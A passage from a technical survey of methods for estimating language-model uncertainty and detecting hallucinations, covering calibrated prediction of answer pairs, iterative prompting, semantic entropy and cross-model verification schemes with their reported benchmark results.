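Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) show in *Experts Don't Cheat* that this assumption holds for a model with the right training. They collect two independent answers to each question, for example from two people, and train a model to predict the pair. They let the model see the first answer while it predicts the second, which they call cheating. The first answer improves the model's prediction of the second only if the model does not already know the true distribution, just as a student who knows the subject gains nothing from looking at a neighbour's answer.

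The theory extends calibration. Ordinary calibration requires a model's probability for an answer to equal the average true probability across all the inputs that the model treats alike. For example, a model that predicts a 50% chance of heads for every coin in a group is calibrated if all the coins are fair. It is also calibrated if half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, although 50% is then wrong for every coin.

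Second-order calibration requires the model to output both the average and the variance of the true probabilities within the group. The variance is zero for the fair coins. For the biased coins, it is 0.16, because each true probability is 0.4 away from the average.

Revealing this variance takes two flips of the same coin, because half of single flips are heads in both groups. Fair coins give two heads 25% of the time, while biased coins give two heads (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 41% of the time. A model that has learned to predict pairs will therefore raise its probability of heads from 50% to 82% (0.41/0.50) after one head from a biased coin, and leave it at 50% after one head from a fair coin.

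Johnson and colleagues prove that this relationship is exact. If a model makes calibrated predictions of pairs, then its predictions for single answers, together with the covariance between the two answers, are second-order calibrated. The reverse also holds, and each second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs. Ordinary training to predict pairs can therefore teach a model to estimate its own epistemic uncertainty, without any assumption about the form of the true distribution.

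The resulting measure of uncertainty for an answer y is the cheat-corrected variance:

V(y) = p(y) [p(y|y) − p(y)]

Here p(y) is the model's initial probability for y, and p(y|y) is its probability for y given y as the first answer. For heads on a biased coin, V is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.50) = 0.16, which matches the variance calculated directly. For a fair coin, V is zero.

If the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals, on average, the squared gap between the model's probability and the true one. This limits how often large gaps can occur. For example, if V averages 0.0005 over a set of inputs, the true probability is within 0.1 of the model's for at least 95% of them. This guarantee is stronger than a lower bound on error because a low V is evidence that the model's probabilities are accurate.

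A related score, the cheat-corrected confidence, is the ratio p(y)/p(y|y). It equals 1 when the model's probability for y is correct and falls as the model relies more on the shown answer. If a calibrated system answers only when this ratio is at least 0.95, no more than 5% of its answers will be ones that the true distribution would never produce. This guarantee depends on the people or process that supplied the training answers, so if they often repeat a misconception, the model will learn it as a legitimate answer.

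The paper includes a test of the variance on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. Some photographs are hard for people, and others are hard only for the model. The main measure was the difference between a method's variance estimate and its actual squared error. This difference was 0.009 and 0.018 for two models trained on pairs, and 0.039 for the best alternative, an ensemble of eight networks. In a harder version with scrambled pixels and extra classes, the ensemble's variance estimate stayed at 0.014, although its actual squared error rose from 0.053 to 0.148. The variance estimates of the two models trained on pairs rose along with their actual error.

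A second experiment used statements about the digits of π, such as "Sure, that's six" or "That's an even number". Johnson and colleagues trained a language model with 19 million parameters on randomly chosen true statements, with early digits appearing more often than late ones. The model had not learned digit 2,506. Given "Sure, that's six" as the first answer, its probability for that sentence rose from 0.8% to 3.2%, and the ratio of the two gives a confidence of 0.25. For "That's an even number", which is more likely to be true of an unknown digit, the confidence was 0.53. The probability of each sentence stayed low because the same fact can be stated in many ways, and the ratio corrects for this without any clustering.

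Filtering the statements by this ratio gave a similar or smaller number of false answers compared with filtering by probability or answer-cluster size. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, mostly for garbled sentences.

In a third test, a model learned to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model's input showed it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, filtering by confidence rejected every route across the ice and kept the longer route around the lake, even though the training data contained no accidents.

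Two answers reveal only the average and the variance of the true probabilities. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the idea to k answers to the same question, called a k-snapshot. Longer snapshots can show more about the shape of the distribution, such as whether the variance comes from a few large errors or many moderate ones, but they require more answers per training question.

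### Whether ordinary chat models copy for the right reason

Ordinary language models do not train on independent pairs of answers. When a web page contains the same question and answer twice, the second copy often comes from the same source as the first, so repeating the earlier answer predicts the text well even if the question has many right answers. Instruction tuning may also lead a chat model to treat an answer in the prompt as a hint from the user, or as one to avoid repeating.

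The table shows how these habits affect the two scores when a model initially gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each.

| Effect of an answer in the prompt | Its new probability | Mutual information | Cheat-corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The model often copies it | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.20 |
| The model always copies it | 1 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| The model usually avoids it | 0.1 | 0.368 | −0.20 |

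Mutual information does not distinguish avoiding an answer from copying it, because the second answer depends on the first either way. The cheat-corrected variance does distinguish them, because avoidance makes it negative. A true variance cannot be negative, so a negative value shows that the model is not calibrated on pairs. Avoidance adds less mutual information when a question has many right answers. If a model knows twenty capitals equally well and never repeats the one in the prompt, the mutual information is only ln(20/19), or 0.051 nats.

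If the model always copies its previous answer, the mutual information equals the entropy of its answers, and iterative prompting gives the same score as semantic entropy but takes more computation. If previous answers in the prompt never affect later ones, the score is always zero. Iterative prompting can outperform semantic entropy only if the amount of copying varies with what the model has learned.

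There is some evidence that language models can copy answers from the prompt selectively, as iterative prompting requires, at least when the type of question is obvious. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on artificial questions that had either a fixed answer, which the model could memorise, or a new random answer each time. A label showed which kind each question was. The trained model copied an answer from the prompt, even a wrong one, when the question had a fixed answer, but not when the answer was random.

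For ordinary text, Ahdritz and colleagues took passages in which a small model was unsure of the next token. They treated the uncertainty as epistemic if a larger model was confident about that token, and as roughly aleatoric if the larger model was also unsure. They then showed the small model the same passage with a candidate token filled in, followed by the original passage, and measured how far its entropy fell. With LLaMA models of 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, this test separated the two kinds of token with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the small model's original entropy.

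The result did not hold across models. The AUROC fell to 0.61 when LLaMA 30B was the small model and LLaMA 65B the large one. For three small models from another family, Pythia, it was only 0.53 or 0.54, no better than the original entropy. The LLaMA result also depended on placing a special token, which marks the start of a new document, between the two copies of the passage. Without any separator, its AUROC dropped from 0.68 to 0.56. One plausible reason is that the separator makes the first copy look like an independent source, which is closer to what the theory assumes.

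The models in that test were trained mainly to continue text, and the test concerned single tokens. Chat models may be more suggestible. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), models answered each question 15 times with no extra context, with correct context and with misleading context. Misleading context led them to give wrong answers to some questions they had answered correctly, and their measured uncertainty stayed low.

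This kind of suggestibility does limited harm when the model answers a question consistently, because iterative prompting uses only the model's own answers and weights them by their initial probability. A false answer with an initial probability of 0.01 can add little to the score, however readily the model copies it. The harm is greater when several answers are common. A model that knows many capitals but copies whichever one it sees will get a high score, which is the false alarm that iterative prompting was supposed to prevent.

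### Tests on programming problems

Sharma and David's code study compares mutual information with semantic entropy. Programs are a demanding test because two programs can look very different but behave identically. To look for an input on which two programs behave differently, they used symbolic execution, which analyses a program's behaviour for whole ranges of inputs at once. If they found none within ten seconds, they placed the programs in the same cluster, so some clusters may contain programs that behave differently.

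OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct wrote five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a collection of problems from programming competitions. Its correctness score on a problem was the share of test cases that the top-ranked program passed. This share averaged 47.2% on easy problems and 25.2% on medium ones. The table gives each uncertainty score's correlation with correctness, which should be strongly negative if the score is useful.

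| Score | Easy problems | Medium problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| Semantic entropy | −0.56 | −0.52 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one quantity that a linear fit to the other explains. On easy problems, mutual information explains about 5% of the variation in correctness, and semantic entropy about 31%. For an older Salesforce model, which passed only 14.7% of test cases on easy problems, the correlations were closer together, at −0.17 for mutual information and −0.24 for semantic entropy. The original version of the mutual information method, which clusters answers by word overlap, had no significant correlation with correctness for either model.

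Sharma and David suggest that mutual information did worse because the problems were unambiguous, leaving little aleatoric uncertainty for it to remove. That explanation fits equal performance better than worse performance. Tomov and colleagues show that, for an ensemble of accurate models, the mutual information between the answer and the weights closely tracks entropy when a question has only one right answer. If iterative prompting approximated this mutual information well, the two scores should have performed about equally.

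Part of the gap may come from how the researchers handled long programs. A program of about 200 tokens has an extremely small total probability, so they divided its log-probability by its length. This also shrinks the effect of the prompt. If adding another program to the prompt multiplies a program's probability by 55, its log-probability rises by 4. Dividing by 200 tokens reduces that rise to 0.02, so the probability used in the calculation rises by only 2%. Mutual information depends on these changes, whereas clustering by behaviour still works if every program has the same probability. A version of semantic entropy that ignored the model's probabilities had a correlation of −0.51 on easy problems, almost as strong as the −0.56 of the version that used them.

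The study's entropy formula is also unusual because it sums −log p over the clusters without weighting each term by p, so rare clusters count heavily. For two clusters with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, ordinary entropy is 0.056 nats, but the unweighted sum is 4.6. The score that did best is therefore partly a count of how many different programs the model wrote. Such a score may be good at detecting errors in code, but using it makes the study a poor test of ordinary entropy against mutual information.

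### Tests on factual questions

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work and concludes that the reported gains from iterative prompting appear mainly on questions with several right answers and are limited on standard questions with one right answer. This fits the theory, since a method that discounts aleatoric uncertainty has little to discount when only one answer is right.

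A test on a newer model was less favourable. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) compared six uncertainty scores on Qwen3-14B in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, using ten samples per question. They fed each score into a small network trained to predict errors, then used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well its predictions guided abstention. This ratio is 0 when a system abstains at random and 1 when it rejects every wrong answer before any right one. The table shows four of the scores on TriviaQA and on AmbigQA, a dataset with many ambiguous questions.

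| Score | TriviaQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.204 | 0.014 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.421 |
| Highest answer probability | 0.738 | 0.483 |
| CoCoA | 0.753 | 0.538 |

CoCoA combines the model's confidence in its main answer with how much that answer differs from the sampled answers. Even the much simpler highest-probability score, which uses the probability of the most likely sampled answer, performed far better than mutual information. Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose the network's settings using the same questions they used for the final results, so all the figures may be somewhat high, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

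The ratio of 0.014 on AmbigQA is especially bad for the method because ambiguous questions are where it should have an advantage. A suggestible model could produce this result by copying the prompt regardless of what it knows. Poor clustering or a weak implementation could also produce it, and the published scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct. The result does show that the mathematical bound does not guarantee good performance with a current model. Qwen3-14B is much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, which may respond to an earlier answer more selectively or be more inclined to follow it.

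### Access to token probabilities

Many of those leading systems would be hard to test in the same way. Sharma and David used older models partly because OpenAI's latest ones did not return the token probabilities that the calculation requires. They had given every answer an equal probability when calculating semantic entropy, and they considered doing the same for mutual information. They decided against it because the method needs the model's actual probabilities to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

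If a system returns only text, a program could in principle estimate the probabilities by sampling many answers after each prompt and counting how many fall in each cluster. With five initial answers and 20 samples after each, this takes 105 generations per question, about ten times as many as semantic entropy typically uses. With 20 samples, the estimate of a probability of 0.5 would still have a standard error of 0.11. Random variation in the counts also tends to make independent answers look dependent, so the estimated mutual information would usually be too high.

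Answer probabilities are also harder to compute for models that reason at length before answering. The probability of a final answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it, so a program cannot obtain it by scoring the answer once. Even with full access to token probabilities, the program would have to estimate the distribution of final answers by sampling. Staliūnaitė and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off.

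## Comparing a model's answers with a second model's

Semantic entropy and iterative prompting both rely on a single model's answers, so neither can detect an error that the model makes every time. A second model can reveal such an error if its training differed enough that it does not make the same mistake.

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-70B ten times who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". Nine answers named Elkie Brooks, and one correctly named Chris Rea. The discrete semantic entropy of these answers is only 0.325 nats, and further samples would mostly repeat the mistake. They then asked Mixtral-8x7B, a weaker model, and all ten of its answers named Chris Rea.

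The second model will also disagree with some correct answers. In the earlier example, the system abstains on every error that varies between samples, which leaves 600 right answers and 48 consistent errors. Suppose the second model disagrees with 36 of the 48 errors and 60 of the 600 right answers. If the system also abstains whenever the models disagree, it gives 540 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and its error rate falls from 7.4% to 2.2%. Losing 60 right answers to avoid 36 wrong ones is worthwhile if each wrong answer loses more than 1.67 points (60/36).

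Recent models also make consistent errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. In a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 88% and 36%. Some of the agreement may reflect a preference for certain option positions, and a few questions may have faulty answer keys.

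Reasoning before answering appears to make a model's errors more consistent, so resampling is less likely to reveal them. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Turning it on raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched, in both models and on all five benchmarks. For the larger model on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, this probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from an average of 37% to 14% across both models and all the benchmarks.

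### Rephrasing the question and asking a verifier

SAC3, short for semantic-aware cross-check consistency, was an early detector that used a second model (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023). It changes both the wording of the question and the model that answers it.

A model writes ten rephrasings of the question, and another prompt removes any whose meaning has changed. The target model answers each rephrasing, and the verifier answers the original question and the rephrasings. A judge model then compares each new question-answer pair with the original pair. Comparing answers alone would not work, because "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "no" to "Does 3691 have a factor other than 1 and itself?"

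The final score is

Z = Z(Q) + λ[Z(M) + Z(QM)]

Each term is the share of new pairs that differ in meaning from the original pair. Z(Q) covers the target's answers to the rephrasings, Z(M) the verifier's answers to the original question, and Z(QM) the verifier's answers to the rephrasings. The weight λ controls the verifier's influence and is normally 1.

In one example, the target model answered that 3691 is not prime because it is divisible by 7 and 13. Three more samples also answered that it is not prime, so a self-consistency score would be zero. When the question was reworded, the same model correctly answered three times that 3691 is prime. The verifier answered every version correctly, so all three terms equal 1 and Z is 3, its maximum.

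The table shows AUROCs for GPT-3.5's answers to two sets of general questions, with the 33-billion-parameter Guanaco as the verifier.

| Evidence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Target, original question | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Target, rephrased questions | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Verifier, original and rephrased questions | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Target's rephrased answers and verifier combined | 0.870 | 0.772 |

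Rephrasing the questions alone raised the AUROC by about 0.07 on both datasets. Adding the verifier raised it further on HotpotQA, where the verifier answered the questions better than the target model did, but not on Natural Questions. Much of SAC3's benefit therefore came from rephrasing the questions.

SAC3's most striking results are on artificial tests. On a balanced set of right and wrong answers about prime numbers, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.659 and rephrasing had 0.994. But every number in the set was prime, so a model that answered "yes" to every question would have separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly without being able to recognise a prime.

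Another test asked whether any US senator had represented a particular state and attended a particular college. On a set of only wrong answers, rephrasing the questions caught 97.0%, but adding Guanaco as a verifier reduced this to 85.6%. Guanaco often refused to answer for lack of information, so it gave little evidence against the wrong answers. A program that uses a verifier therefore has to handle refusals separately from agreement and disagreement.

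### Using disagreement to decide when to search

A system that detects a doubtful answer can look for more information before it abstains. *Retrieve Only When It Needs* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes Rowen, a system that searches the web only when answers conflict. ChatGPT first answers the question and writes six rephrasings of it. ChatGPT and a verifier, Qwen-Max, then answer each rephrasing, and Rowen calculates the share of the six on which they agree. If this share is below a threshold, Rowen searches Google and ChatGPT uses the results to revise its original answer.

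This cross-model version raised ChatGPT's truthfulness score on TruthfulQA from 47.9% to 56.3%. Its accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, rose from 61.4% to 72.4%. These gains include the benefit of the search results. The best competing system, which also searched selectively but did not use a second model, scored 55.1% and 71.0%, about one point lower on each.

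Ding and colleagues also compared ChatGPT's English answers with its Chinese ones. This did slightly better than using a second model, scoring 57.4% on TruthfulQA and 74.0% on StrategyQA. As with SAC3's rephrasings, some errors that repeat under one form of a question apparently disappear under another. Using both checks raised the scores to 59.3% and 75.6%, and the system ran searches for 23% of TruthfulQA questions and 20% of StrategyQA questions.

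### The limit of self-consistency

SAC3 and Rowen do not settle whether a better formula could get the same information from the target model's repeated answers. Xue and colleagues tested this by estimating the highest AUROC that any self-consistency score could achieve.

They sampled ten answers a₁ to a₁₀ from the target model at temperature 1. An entailment model then gave each pair a score E between 0 and 1 for how strongly one answer implies the other. These scores form the self-entailment matrix:

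P_self(j,k) = E(aⱼ, aₖ)

If the verifier's ten answers are b₁ to b₁₀, the cross-entailment matrix is

P_cross(j,k) = E(aⱼ, bₖ)

The simplest score from either matrix is the mean pairwise distance:

MPD(P) = 1 − mean of all entries of P

In the song example, suppose E is exactly 1 when two answers name the same singer and 0 otherwise. Nine answers naming Elkie Brooks and one naming Chris Rea give 81 + 1 = 82 matching entries out of 100, so the self-distance is 0.18. Only the Chris Rea answer matches the verifier's answers, and it matches all ten, so the cross-distance is 0.90. The measured values, 0.183 and 0.922, differ slightly because a real entailment model rarely gives scores of exactly 0 or 1.

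Semantic entropy and several other scores are also functions of the self-entailment matrix. To look for a better function, Xue and colleagues used a graph convolutional network, a neural network for data about connected items. Each answer is a node in the graph, and the entailment scores set the strength of the links between nodes. The network repeatedly updates each node using its neighbours, then predicts whether the target's answer is a hallucination. Xue and colleagues trained it on questions with known verdicts and measured its AUROC on separate test data.

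The network can represent a wide range of functions, so its AUROC is an estimate of the highest AUROC that any score based on the self-entailment matrix can reach. For three target models on SQuAD and TriviaQA, the best existing score was very close to this estimate. Different scores did best in different tests, but mean pairwise distance was consistently among the stronger ones.

Such a ceiling exists partly because, when all ten answers agree, the matrix is essentially the same whether they are right or wrong, so no score computed from it can separate the two cases. Suppose all ten agree for 30% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones. Then 24% of the pairs of one wrong and one right answer are ties, on which any score does no better than chance. Even if the score ranks every other pair correctly, its AUROC cannot exceed 1 − 0.24/2 = 0.88. If a verifier agreed with every right answer and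 disagreed with three quarters of the consistent errors, the ties would fall to 6% and the limit would rise to 0.97.

The network's result is an estimate, and a different network or more training data might give a somewhat higher ceiling. The result also applies only to entailment scores between repeated answers to the same question. Rephrasing the question and asking the target model to evaluate its own answers provide other information, which can catch some consistent errors.

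### What the verifier adds

Xue and colleagues next trained a network on both matrices. The estimated ceiling rose clearly, and on TriviaQA it rose even when Llama-3-70B was the target and the verifier was weaker. A less accurate model can still help if it correctly answers some questions that the target does not, as Mixtral did in the song example.

In the ideal case, the cross-entailment matrix measures correctness directly. If the verifier were always right and the entailment scores were accurate probabilities, the mean of the matrix would be the probability that a random answer from the target was right. Real verifiers are sometimes wrong, so the target's own consistency remains useful. A weighted average of the two distances,

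(1 − λ)MPD(P_self) + λMPD(P_cross),

came close to the new ceiling with a suitable choice of λ. This average ignores how much the verifier's own answers vary. If the verifier guesses differently every time, its cross-distance from a correct answer is high, just as it is when the verifier consistently gives another answer.

The experiments covered 20 target-verifier pairs made from five models. With Llama-3-70B, a strong verifier, the largest AUROC gain over self-consistency for each of the other four models as the target averaged 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Every pair improved on self-consistency alone, but weaker verifiers helped most when the program called them on only some questions.

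The five models were two versions of Llama 2, Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and merlinite-7b, all several generations behind the systems of late 2026.

### Calling the verifier only on uncertain questions

Running a large verifier on every question can take far more compute than running the target, so Xue and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. A program first computes the self-distance from ten target answers. It accepts the target's answer if the self-distance is below a lower threshold and marks it as a hallucination if the self-distance is above an upper threshold. The program samples ten verifier answers and computes the cross-distance only if the self-distance falls between the two thresholds. It then accepts the target's answer if the cross-distance is below a third threshold.

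If the lower threshold is 0.1, the song question's self-distance of 0.183 leads to a verifier call, and the cross-distance of 0.922 exposes the error. If the lower threshold is 0.2, the program accepts the wrong singer without calling the verifier. The rule saves compute by skipping the verifier for the most consistent answers, but Hamidieh and colleagues found that cross-model disagreement reveals errors among these too.

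Xue and colleagues say the rule achieves high performance with very little computation. The table shows the share of questions that needed a verifier call to keep a given part of the AUROC gain, with Llama-3-70B as the verifier.

| Share of the gain kept | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 48.5% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 53.0% | 52.0% |
| 90% | 83.0% | 70.5% | 65.0% |
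| 95% | 86.5% | 78.5% | 72.0% |

Keeping 95% of the gain saves only 13.5% to 28% of the verifier calls. The rule is more useful when a smaller improvement is acceptable, since keeping 70% of the gain requires calling the verifier on fewer than half the questions. Choosing questions at random would probably require calls on about 70% of them for the same gain.

The total cost also depends on the relative sizes of the models. Xue and colleagues estimate the extra compute, relative to self-consistency alone, as

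p × N_v/N_t

where p is the share of questions sent to the verifier, and N_v and N_t are the numbers of parameters in the verifier and target. With a 13-billion-parameter target and a 70-billion-parameter verifier, checking every question adds about 5.4 times the original compute. Calling the verifier on 78.5% of questions still adds 4.2 times. The original compute already includes ten samples from the target, so the whole procedure takes about as much as 52 single answers from the smaller model.

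A small verifier adds relatively little compute when the target model is large. Mixtral-8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token, so checking every answer from a 70-billion-parameter target would add about 18% to the target's compute. Mixtral gave some of the best results when very little compute was available for verification, while Llama-3-70B was the best verifier when more was available.

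Choosing the thresholds also requires labelled data. Xue and colleagues used 400 questions with known answers, and the resulting thresholds worked nearly as well on other questions from the same dataset. A theorem in the paper limits how far the AUROC can fall, but only loosely. With 20 candidate values for each of two thresholds and 150 examples each of right and wrong answers, the limit is 0.40. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that the thresholds transfer to other questions, but they do not cover questions on a different subject.

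### Whether the second model or the extra compute helps

A verifier also gives the detector more answers, which could explain some of the improvement. Xue and colleagues compared detection using ten answers from the target model with detection using a total of 20 from both models. They cite earlier work in which self-consistency improved little beyond three to five samples, so the extra answers probably do not explain a gain of 0.10.

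A stricter test keeps the total number of answers fixed. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, drew about 40 answers per question, either all from one model or split equally among a team of models. They pooled the team's answers, chose the most common one and computed semantic entropy over the whole pool. If two models each give 20 identical answers but disagree, the pooled entropy is 0.693 nats, although each model's own entropy is zero.

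The tests covered 11 sets of questions and teams drawn from 15 models. Among 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, the average AUROC was 5.6% higher than that of the median member using the full sample budget, but only 1.8% higher than that of the best member. A 1.8% gain would raise an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.815. Still, 92% of these teams beat their best member.

Among teams chosen only for being evenly matched, some of them weak, 68% had a higher AUROC than their best member. Weak models more often disagree with a correct answer, which raises the entropy and makes that answer look doubtful. These results concern errors in the team's majority answer, so they do not directly show how well a verifier detects errors in a fixed target model's answer.

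Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether a single verifier answer could replace ten samples from the target. They used open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They also tried a check in which the verifier generates no answer. A program gives the verifier the question and the target's answer, and reads the probability p_v that the verifier assigns to each of the answer's T tokens. The cross-model perplexity is

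CMP = exp[−(1/T) Σ ln p_v(token)]

A one-token answer has a perplexity of 1.25 if the verifier gives it a probability of 0.8, and 50 if the probability is 0.02. High perplexity is a sign of error. This check needs the verifier's token probabilities but not the target's, so the target can be a closed model.

The table gives average AUROCs for pairs in which the verifier's accuracy was more than five percentage points above the target's. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and one version of TriviaQA includes a passage to help answer the question.

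| Check | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Ten target samples, semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |

One answer from a verifier beat ten samples from the target on three of the four tests. The GSM8K mathematics result is less convincing evidence for comparing models, because some of the verifiers were far better than the targets. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 90% of the problems, while one of the targets it checked solved 24%. Disagreement with such a verifier usually means that the target is wrong, but a system that can run the better model could use its answer instead. The gains that Xue and colleagues found with weaker verifiers are better evidence.

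Perplexity takes less compute than generating a verifier answer, especially for long answers, but a correct answer can score badly because of its wording. Perplexity also did badly for some closely matched models. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA with passages, the models' accuracies differed by one percentage point and perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance. The entropy of Mistral's own tokens had an AUROC of 0.847. Gorbett and Jana suggest that disagreement loses its value when the two models have similar gaps in their knowledge.

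Tests with more recent models also suggest that additional verifiers may bring little benefit. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, checked 847 existing responses against new samples from several models. They used the F1 score, which balances the share of errors caught against the share of warnings that are correct. Taking all the samples from Claude 4 Sonnet instead lowered F1 from 65.1 to 62.0 for whole responses and from 49.2 to 48.5 for single sentences. Claude 4 Sonnet was already acting as a second model, because the responses came from a 2023 dataset and it could not have written them. The drop therefore measures the value of adding verifiers beyond the first.

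## Separating disagreement between models from variation within each

Answers pooled from several models can differ because each model's own answers vary, or because each model answers consistently but the models disagree. The pooled semantic entropy that Till and colleagues used rises in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

A standard identity splits the pooled entropy into two parts. Let pᵢ be model i's distribution over answer clusters, and let p̄ be the average of these distributions over K models. Then

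H(p̄) = (1/K) Σ H(pᵢ) + (1/K) Σ D(pᵢ‖p̄)

The first term on the right is the average variation within models. The second is the average divergence of the models from their mean distribution p̄, which measures the disagreement between them. The identity follows from writing each divergence as −H(pᵢ) − Σ pᵢ(c) ln p̄(c), where the sum runs over clusters c. Averaging over the models turns the last term into H(p̄), and moving the entropies to the other side gives the result.

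The table shows three cases with two models and a question about a birth year.

| Model A | Model B | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1947 | Always 1974 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Each year half the time | Each year half the time | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Always 1947 | Always 1947 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the same whether or not 1947 is correct. If both models always give the same wrong answer, both terms are zero and the error cannot be detected from these distributions.

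In the song example, Llama-3-70B named the wrong singer nine times in ten and Mixtral always named the right one. The pooled entropy is 0.688 nats, of which 0.526 comes from disagreement between the models.

The identity has the same form as the Bayesian split of total entropy, with real models in place of plausible settings of one model's weights. The between-model term is the mutual information between an answer and which model gave it. With K models, its maximum is ln K, which it reaches when no two models ever give the same answer.

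### Collaborative Entropy

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, use this sum as an uncertainty score for a group of models, which they call Collaborative Entropy:

CoE = (1/K) Σ SEᵢ + Σ wᵢ D(pᵢ‖p̄)

SEᵢ is model i's semantic entropy. The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and p̄ is now the weighted average of the distributions. If the weights are equal, the score equals the semantic entropy of the pooled answers, but separating its two parts can still help in choosing what to do next. A clearer prompt may help when variation within models is high, while high disagreement between models calls for outside evidence.

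Sun and colleagues interpret high variation within models and low disagreement between them as a sign that a question has several reasonable answers. This can be misleading, because two models that guess a person's birthday from the same list of plausible dates produce the same pattern.

They tested the score on 200 TriviaQA questions with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then added a Mistral model. The table shows the AUROCs.

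| Score | Two models | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Average semantic entropy | 0.670 | 0.687 |
| Between-model term alone | 0.661 | 0.716 |
| Collaborative Entropy | 0.683 | 0.772 |

An AUROC from 200 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the differences with two models mean little. The gain with three models is larger, but abstention did not improve. After the system rejected the most uncertain 5%, 10% or 20% of questions, its accuracy was the same to three decimal places whether it used Collaborative Entropy or the within-model term alone. On SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.878 with three models and 0.811 with two copies of each, which added samples but no independent source of knowledge.

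The divergence of each model from the average has the practical advantage of always being finite. Because p̄ includes pᵢ with weight wᵢ, the divergence of pᵢ from p̄ is at most ln(1/wᵢ). The divergence of p̄ from pᵢ would be infinite whenever another model gave an answer that model i never gives.

Sun and colleagues also argue that this asymmetry makes the score better than symmetric alternatives. As evidence, they report that a procedure for combining the models' answers raised accuracy by 39.0% with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and by 20.5% to 27.5% with three symmetric measures. However, the published procedure first replaces each model's distribution with its single most common answer, then multiplies the model's weight by one minus the entropy of the result. A single answer has zero entropy, so the weights never change. The choice of divergence therefore cannot affect the combined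 answer, and the reported differences must have another cause.

### A measure based on similarity

Hamidieh and colleagues avoid clusters and measure how similar the answers are. A small language model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine of the angle between two lists gives their similarity s. Let r₁ to rₙ be the target model's answers and q₁ to qₙ another model's. The three scores are

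AU = 1 − mean of s(rⱼ, rₖ)

TU = 1 − mean of s(rⱼ, qₖ), averaged over the other models

EU = TU − AU

AU, TU and EU stand for aleatoric, total and epistemic uncertainty. "Aleatoric" is a loose label, because a model's guesses at a birthday it doesn't know also vary, and that variation comes from missing knowledge. AU is the self-distance from the two-stage rule of Xue and colleagues, and TU is the cross-distance averaged over several models, though with a different measure of similarity. EU is TU minus AU, which in the song example is 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72.

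These scores depend on which model's answer the system is checking, whereas Collaborative Entropy gives one score for the whole group. Suppose two models always answer "Canberra" and a third always answers "Sydney". Collaborative Entropy is 0.637 nats for the group. The cross-distance to the other two models is 0.5 for each model that answers "Canberra" and 1 for the one that answers "Sydney". The minority answer therefore gets a higher uncertainty score under cross-distance, which is useful when the majority is usually right.

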